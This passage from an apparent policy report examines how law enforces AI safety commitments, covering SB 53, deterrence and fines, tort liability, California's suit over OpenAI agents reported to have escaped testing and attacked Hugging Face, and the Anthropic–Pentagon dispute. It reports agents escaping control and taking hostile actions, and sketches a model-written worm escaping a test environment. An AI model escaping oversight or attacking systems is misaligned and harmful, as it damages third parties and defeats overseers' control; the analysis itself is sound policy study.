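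OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, and it said the model had not shown such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents, thought the original wording was clear.

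The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty has followed. The argument resumed after the Hugging Face hack in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for models it used internally on a large scale.

### What an enforcer would have to prove

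SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. To win a case over GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general would have to show that

1. the Preparedness Framework was the document that SB 53 bound OpenAI to follow
2. its wording required the extra safeguards for a model like this one
3. OpenAI did not have them in place when it released the model.

OpenAI could contest even the first of these. In May it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements, so its lawyers might dispute which promises were binding in February.

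The second would probably decide the case. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often interpret it against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state here. But courts are also reluctant to penalise anyone who lacked fair notice of what the law required, which would favour OpenAI. The fair-notice argument seems weaker than usual when the company chose the words and could have changed them before the release. If OpenAI's explanation in the safety report changed the rule rather than clarifying it, the company may have had to publish the justification that SB 53 requires for material changes.

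The state could prove a breach much more easily if it won the argument about wording. On the Midas Project's reading, the "high" rating is enough, and OpenAI announced that rating itself. On OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for this and relies on proxies and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not rule autonomy out, especially since an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. But the state would normally bear the burden of proof in court, so the lack of a definitive test would help OpenAI.

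A later allegation would need much less inside evidence to prove. In the framework it published in May, OpenAI says it will give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its Preparedness Framework, which does not cover loss of control, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

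Anyone can read a safety report and see that the tiers are missing. OpenAI might answer that it assigned them privately, which the attorney general could check by asking for the assessments and looking at their dates. If it did, the dispute would be about whether it had to publish them. A skipped safeguard is harder to prove, because the evidence may be spread across code, settings and engineers' memories.

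Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the GPT-5.3-Codex case "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and tells the truth about it. But heavier penalties would make vague plans more attractive because they are hard to break. Larger fines would work better if the law also set minimum standards for what companies must promise in their plans.

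### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance of punishment, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

A frontier developer that breaks a safety rule often gains time. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, or roughly $36 million a day. If a company of that size could release a model a week early by skipping a safeguard, and this raised its revenue by 10% for that week, it would gain about $25 million.

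California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Even if punishment were certain, a company that gained $25 million from a single violation would still be $24 million better off after paying the maximum fine. New York's law takes effect in January, with maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties in Illinois's law have not taken effect yet.

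The last column of the table assumes a 10% chance of punishment. Nobody knows the real chance, so this figure is invented, like the $25 million gain.

| Maximum fine | Amount for a company with $13 billion in revenue | Time to earn it | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | 40 minutes | $100,000 |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | 2 hours | $300,000 |
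| EU, general-purpose models | $390 million | 11 days | $39 million |

A fine set as a percentage of turnover grows with the company. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue (0.03 × 365) for a company of any size. A fixed fine becomes smaller relative to revenue as the company grows. A developer at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million a year would take in $1 million in about 17.5 hours, and one with $50 billion would do so in about 10.5 minutes.

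In the example, the EU's maximum fine would be just enough to deter the early release. If the chance of punishment fell from 10% to 5%, the expected fine would drop to $19.5 million, less than the $25 million gain. When a company can hide a breach inside a closed system, even a very large fine may not deter it, so deterrence requires both better detection and larger fines.

The attorney general could try to prove several violations, since California's limit applies to each one. If the chance of punishment is 10%, offsetting a $25 million gain would take 250 violations, each fined the maximum. It is unclear whether a court would count a missing safeguard as one violation or as one for every day the model was available. Under SB 1047's formula, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million for a model that used $1 billion of computing power.

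A company accused of breaking the law stands to lose more than the official fine. It may also face legal bills, months of distraction, lost customers and a court order to stop what it was doing. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, the company was expected to file for a public share offering within weeks, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. A lawsuit at such a moment could easily cost a company more than $1 million. But a company may suffer many of these losses even when the accusation is false, so the threat of them is a reason to avoid being accused as well as a reason to comply.

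Becker's condition also assumes that a company weighs gains and penalties as a single person would. An executive might gain a bonus or a promotion from an early release, while shareholders pay the fine two years later. In its suit, Florida tries to address this by seeking to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

### When a fine becomes a price

A fine that is too small may increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this at ten private daycare centres in Haifa, Israel, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). The centres closed at 4 p.m., but some parents regularly came late, so a teacher had to stay with their children.

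The researchers counted late arrivals for 20 weeks. At the start of the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child whose parent was more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, late arrivals at the six centres rose to about twice the earlier rate, while there was no such increase at the other four. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate.

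One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that didn't depend on guilt. Parents may not have known how the centre would respond to lateness, and they learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen.

If managers at an AI company believe that breaking a published safety promise would be shameful, or would provoke a severe response from the state, a $1 million penalty might reassure them that a breach is less serious than they had feared.

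But the experiment involved only ten centres in one city, and the fine was tiny, so it doesn't show that large fines backfire. Under Becker's theory, a fine of 1,000 shekels would have brought nearly all the parents in on time. Parents also had a personal relationship with the teachers, while a company deals with the state through lawyers. And a lawsuit by the state is a public accusation of lawbreaking, which carries more stigma than an extra charge on a monthly bill. The result is a good reason to worry about SB 53's fixed maximum, but it is weak evidence about a fine of 3% of turnover.

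### Negligence, step by step

People harmed by an AI system can also sue under tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongful injury. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagined a case that closely resembles what happened two years later. Researchers testing a powerful model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a weakness in the test environment and damages other people's machines.

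The most common claim would be negligence. The injured person, the plaintiff, has to prove four things.

Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure anyone they foreseeably put at risk, or damage that person's property. A developer that tests hacking agents plainly puts the owners of connected computers at risk. The duty is narrower when the loss is purely financial. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak could not recover income lost when residents moved away, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' property. If an AI agent disabled a cloud provider, thousands of shops that depended on it might be unable to recover their lost income for the same reason.

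**Breach.** The plaintiff must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand offered a formula for this in 1947, under which someone is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. If a $5 million improvement to a test environment would have prevented a 10% chance of $100 million in damage, leaving it out was careless, since 0.1 × $100 million is $10 million. But nobody can calculate P with much confidence for a new model, and the best evidence about it belongs to the developer.

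Courts therefore also look at what statutes require and what other companies do. Breaking a safety statute can be powerful evidence of negligence, and so can falling below the industry's usual practice. Industry practice could help a plaintiff if other developers contain their models better than the defendant does, but if they are all equally lax, the defendant will point out that it did what everyone does. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on instructions in a prompt to restrain them. A court can still find that a whole industry has been careless, but a plaintiff would need strong expert evidence to persuade it.

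The plaintiff must prove causation, which means showing that the developer's carelessness led to the injury. Part of this would be unusually easy for Hugging Face because OpenAI has said its agents carried out the attack. Most victims would find it harder. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company built it.

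A plaintiff who can identify the model must still show that a reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. The natural way to test this is to rerun the same model with the precaution in place. OpenAI has withdrawn the unreleased model involved in the July attack, so a plaintiff's experts might need a court order to run it.

When a criminal misuses a model, the developer can argue that the criminal's choice broke the chain of causation. That defence usually fails if the misuse was foreseeable, and AI companies have warned about misuse for years, which could help plaintiffs. But van der Merwe and colleagues expect courts in some states to refuse to hear such claims, much as some courts have protected gun manufacturers.

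A claim for compensation requires damage, so a near miss doesn't produce one. If a model escapes from a test, copies some files and harms nobody, the developer owes no one compensation, even if it was extremely careless. Harms spread thinly over millions of people are also hard to litigate, as are harms to society such as interference in an election.

A plaintiff can sometimes win without proving carelessness. Courts impose strict liability, or liability without fault, for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as storing explosives in a populated area. Training or testing a model that can carry out cyberattacks might qualify, but judges rarely add new activities to this category.

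Given all this, van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should support regulation and not replace it. They still give several good reasons to keep it:

- A court can judge each case on its facts, even if no legislator foresaw the conduct.
- A company will find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than a single agency.
- A developer that breaks a safety rule may have to compensate victims as well as pay a fine, which raises the F in Becker's formula.
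- Following every regulation does not usually protect a careless company from liability, so the company has a reason to do more than the regulations require.

Plaintiffs can also demand internal documents and question employees under oath before a trial. For a closed system, this evidence may be as valuable as the compensation.

The main practical weakness of litigation is that it is slow. A final judgment can take years, and most viable claims settle first, so judges have few chances to say what reasonable care requires. The threat of a long and expensive case may still influence a company.

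### Harms larger than a company can pay

Lawsuits also do little to prevent the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. As Steven Shavell, a Harvard law professor, explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a company that could cause a loss far greater than its assets will ignore the part it could never pay and take too little care.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets faces a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. A precaution costing $400 million would halve the risk. For society this is an excellent investment, since it reduces the expected loss by

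0.005 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion.

Under strict liability, the company would lose at most its $50 billion. The precaution would save it only

0.005 × $50 billion = $250 million,

which is less than the precaution costs, so a company that considered only its own finances would not take it.

Shavell found that a negligence rule suffers less from this problem. In the same example, suppose a court would regard the precaution as reasonable care. A company that took it would owe nothing even if the disaster happened, so the precaution would remove the whole expected liability of 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million. Spending $400 million on it would then be worthwhile. This incentive depends on the court being able to tell, after a disaster, whether the company took the precaution. It also fails if the precaution costs more than $500 million, although society would benefit from it at any cost up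 to $2.5 billion.

In an earlier article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that liability works better when companies understand their risks much better than officials do, because it lets them choose their precautions. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI, so his theory does not settle which approach is better overall. It does suggest regulating the largest risks, even if officials are less well informed, because no later payment could be big enough to deter companies from taking them.

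Legislators could also require developers to carry insurance. Insurers would have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more, but they would need access to the same closed systems, and no single insurer could cover a $500 billion loss.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Official action against OpenAI increased in 2026. A coalition of states subpoenaed the company on 12 June, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). That month, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, making ten claims about ChatGPT, including deceptive practices and negligence. After the Hugging Face hack, Pennsylvania joined other states in demanding more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

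California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena at the end of September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two laws on its title page, neither of them SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the whole community shares.

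These older laws let the state avoid some of the problems with SB 53. The state does not have to show that the Hugging Face hack met the definition of a critical safety incident. To show that OpenAI misled people, it can compare what the company told the public about its tests with what it did. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Nuisance law also lets a court stop a continuing danger before it causes a disaster.

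The state still has to prove its case, including its allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A court might treat that as evidence of poor monitoring, as the complaint does, or as evidence that the company did not know. Nuisance law requires a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public, and OpenAI may argue that it has fixed the faults. Company spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said the company took the problem seriously and would continue to work with Bonta's office.

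According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The complaint describes the company's response to the subpoenas as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, even a legal demand from the country's most populous state had produced little after six weeks. A judge can now order OpenAI to hand over documents and penalise it if it refuses.

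The size of the penalty would depend heavily on counting. The state wants up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), which also reports that agents took about 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost

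80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

If each hostile action counted, the total would be

17,600 × $2,500 × 2 = $88 million.

A court could instead count misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A general law from before the AI era could therefore produce a much larger fine than SB 53. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits it made unlawfully and to order it to stop its risky practices, which might matter more to the company than either fine.

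Bonta may also have authority under an agreement with OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it needed his office's consent to restructure its commercial arm. In return, it signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting. The committee can stop a model's release, but the danger in July came from a test.

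Promises made to an attorney general could be easier to enforce than a public framework, because the attorney general helped negotiate them and can say what they were meant to achieve. But in May, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal, arguing that it did not adequately protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

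### A private attempt to stop development

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a far more ambitious case in San Francisco, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported in November 2026 that the suit relies on California's unfair competition laws and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

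The nonprofits have a harder task than Bonta. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused any such loss. A judge may also think that elected legislators should decide whether to halt an industry. The suit could still produce useful evidence if it lasts long enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents.

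### Europe's ladder of measures

The European Commission can increase the pressure on a developer in stages. Under the AI Act it can

- request documents and information
- evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so
- require the company to comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also open a structured dialogue with the company and make any commitments the company offers about systemic risk legally binding. It can fine the company up to 3% of turnover for breaking the Act's main duties, refusing access to a model, or giving incomplete or misleading answers. The last of these could be especially useful with closed systems, because the Commission would need to prove only that the company had withheld something or misled it, not that a model was dangerous.

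The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties. Mätzler describes this as a change from the cooperative supervision of the previous year. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing.

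If the Commission based a case on an internal test, it would still have to persuade a court that the Act covers such tests. Withdrawing a popular model would also disrupt the many European businesses that had built products on it, so officials may be least willing to use the strongest measures.

By early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine under SB 53 or under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and none had ordered a developer to withdraw a model. No court had decided what a safety framework requires when a company calls its own wording ambiguous.

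## When the law blocks or punishes restraint

Law can also work against responsible conduct. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Other laws discourage caution less directly, for example by making it risky for rivals to agree to slow down.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, which caused little trouble for two years. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, awarded it an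 agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

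According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. The open dispute was therefore about who should have the final say, not about a particular weapon or surveillance programme.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep dangerous suppliers out of its systems. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

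Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

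Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 2,000 times the largest fine California can impose for one violation of SB 53. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and a court order has blocked the broadest measures, so the actual loss should be smaller. Still, a company comparing the two could conclude that breaking a published safety promise is much less risky than refusing a powerful customer.

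### Two laws and two rulings

Each designation went to a different court. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, issued the second ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California federal court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
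| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael, in his four-page risk assessment, had complained about its statements to the press. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Lin also found that Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government acted, and that nothing in the record showed officials seriously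 considering milder measures. Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

The government had by then abandoned its main technical argument, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Once a model is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

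The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law as covering even a supplier with good intentions. The limits Anthropic trains into Claude had sometimes stopped government users from completing tasks. In one case in the California record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes another episode that worried the Pentagon. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

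Anthropic also argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company would still shape every new version and that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, likewise argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers.

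The rulings are partly compatible, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but they conflict over motive. Lin's account fits the orders of 27 February much better, since they attacked Anthropic's ideology and were meant to cut off business unrelated to the military. The D.C. Circuit's account is more plausible for the narrower decision to keep Claude out of military systems, because a supplier that had quietly refused the same clause would have caused the same practical problem. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, four days after those orders, so the motives were probably not entirely separate.

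The designation under the 2018 law has stayed in force throughout. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it. The court contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

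On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to the rehearing. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive, though that is a short record for a forecast.

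### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's best argument is about democracy. Voters can remove a president, Congress can ban a weapon or stop paying for it, and courts can halt illegal surveillance, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. People who admire Anthropic's limits might feel differently if another company refused to let the military use its model to defend an ally.

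A supplier's limits also create a practical problem, because commanders would not want an operation to depend on the supplier answering the phone. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits.

This is a good reason to buy from someone else and to keep Claude out of systems that soldiers rely on, including those built by contractors. It does not explain why a company that makes aircraft parts should be barred from using Claude for payroll. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for that ban. They also told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply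 Chain Risk "Designation"*.

The scope of "all lawful uses" also depends on how well the law has kept up with technology. Amodei's objection to surveillance was an example of this pacing problem, since a use can be lawful because legislators never considered it. The government could fairly answer that Anthropic should persuade Congress to change the law.

Closed systems made the dispute harder to settle. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. If opacity and a lack of trust are enough to justify exclusion, officials could exclude almost any frontier developer they fell out with.

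Some features of a government measure help to show whether it is an ordinary limit on a company's discretion or a penalty for restraint:

- An ordinary limit goes about as far as the problem does. Ending a contract deals with a restriction the customer dislikes, while banning unrelated business adds a punishment.
- It applies to companies that keep quiet as well as to those that criticise the government. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" clause for all of the Pentagon's AI contracts in January, which counts in the government's favour.
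- Officials assess the danger before they announce the measure. Michael's assessment is dated three days after Hegseth's announcement.
- Officials then behave as if the danger were real. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

On this evidence, the February orders were a penalty. It is harder to say whether the exclusion under the 2018 law was also one, because its scope roughly matches the Pentagon's concern but its timing does not.

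### One national rule or many state rules

Congress could also remove rules that require restraint. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a federal framework. For three years after enactment, it would preempt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek reported that nobody had formally introduced the bill by early December. The next Congress begins on 3 January.

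The draft would put at risk the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, along with California's proposed AB 1 and SB 27. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive because it relies on general laws about business practices and public nuisance, though the final wording could change that. A company could still choose to be careful, but for three years no state could use a law about model development to require it.

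There are reasonable arguments for a single national rule. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so conflicting state definitions and deadlines would create work without making anyone safer. A strict California rule can also determine what people in Ohio can use, although they have no vote in California. And the federal government has intelligence about foreign threats that state officials lack.

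Critics of preemption can point out that Congress has not yet enacted any rules to replace the state laws. The three state laws also differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests, because they share most of their definitions. Legislators can learn from the results where the laws do differ, as they may from Illinois's audits. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

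At METR's faster rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would double more than eight times in three years (36 / 4.3 ≈ 8.4). If the federal framework turned out to be weak, states could not repair it during that time.

Congress could instead set a minimum and let states add to it. The Clean Air Act similarly lets California seek permission to set stricter limits on car pollution, which other states may copy. For AI, a federal law could standardise definitions and reporting forms, where uniformity saves the most effort, and leave states free to require audits or stronger whistleblower protection. Developers would still face some differences between states, but they would not have to count training compute in several ways.

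### Can rivals agree to slow down?

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. On 4 September, the legislators behind the three state laws (Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois) urged the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they called it a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework and wanted third parties to verify it. They presented it as a response to the speed of AI progress, not a replacement for legislation.

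Competition law can hinder restraint because it exists to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including price-fixing and many agreements to limit output, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. A developer that decides alone to delay a model does not break this rule, because it has made no agreement.

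Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety and said that argument belonged in Congress.

How much legal risk a pact carried would therefore depend on its terms.

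| Term of the pact | Likely position under American law |
|---|---|
| Companies share information about incidents and failed safeguards | Usually acceptable if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Companies use the same safety tests before release | Often acceptable if rivals can join and each company makes its own release decisions |
| No company trains a larger model for six months | Serious risk, because the agreement limits output and innovation |

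The last term is closest to what "pacing" means. Companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge the pact, but a favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs from suing for three times their losses. Officials can also change their minds or use an investigation as pressure. In 2019 the department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to cut emissions by more than the Trump administration wanted. It closed the case early in 2020 without bringing charges.

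Rivals can lawfully get a similar result in other ways. They may jointly lobby for a legal limit. A state can also protect an agreement from federal competition law if it clearly authorises the agreement and actively supervises it. An open letter from three legislators does not meet either condition, and a private verifier cannot substitute for the state. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government approve voluntary agreements and gives participants a defence.

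It would be simpler for a legislature to impose the limit itself, as SB 27 would, because each company would then be obeying a statute. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has asked governments to do this in 2027. He wrote that industry standards are a good first step but "aren't enough on their own".

The EU is somewhat more open to joint restraint. Its competition law can exempt an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, shares the benefits with consumers, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An AI pact that raised safety standards would look more like the washing-machine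 agreement, but its members would still have to show that a less restrictive agreement would not have worked.

### What directors owe shareholders

The law usually doesn't require directors to choose whatever earns the most money. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but judges rarely overturn a decision that directors made honestly and with adequate information. Other states take a similar approach. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois court refused to make the Chicago Cubs install lights for night games, even though a shareholder argued that they would increase profits.

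A board could therefore justify delaying a model as protection against accidents, lawsuits and lost customers. The delay would be harder to defend if the board said it was sacrificing shareholders' money for the public good. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, tried to protect its community-minded culture at another shareholder's expense. A Delaware judge rejected the attempt, holding that a for-profit company could not openly aim not to maximise its value for shareholders. In practice, the ruling probably limits how directors explain a cautious decision more than whether they can make one.

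Duties to shareholders can also encourage caution. Directors may not knowingly break the law for profit. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, which had no board-level system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. Frontier developers' boards could face similar claims if they ignored the risks of their companies' models.

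Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm. Under Delaware law, directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This makes expensive restraint, such as withholding a model, easier to defend. But a board may also weigh the same interests and decide to release the model.

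Only shareholders can sue over that balance, not members of the public affected by the company's decisions. In a private company, they need at least 2% of the shares, which would be $10 billion of stock if the company were worth $500 billion. Once the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough. Shareholders can also vote to give up public benefit status. In the Pentagon dispute, that status would have helped Anthropic's directors answer an investor who wanted the contract, but it gave them no protection from the government.

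### Rules that cross state and national borders

A state can influence companies far outside its borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs affected. By the same reasoning, California can probably set safety conditions for a model that a Texas company sells to Californians. It is less clear that California could regulate a model that staff in Texas use only on computers there. The state would have to rely on another connection, such as the company's sales or offices in California.

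A foreign developer with no business in California would be even harder to reach, because officials would need help from foreign authorities to get its records or collect a fine. The EU regulates foreign providers when they enter its market and can at least threaten their access to customers there.

Opponents of strict rules often warn that they will drive AI development abroad. Moving a laboratory does not help if the duty depends on where the company sells its model. Suppose a developer with $13 billion in annual revenue earns 20% of it in Europe, an invented share. To escape a duty tied to European sales, it would have to give up

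0.2 × $13 billion = $2.6 billion a year,

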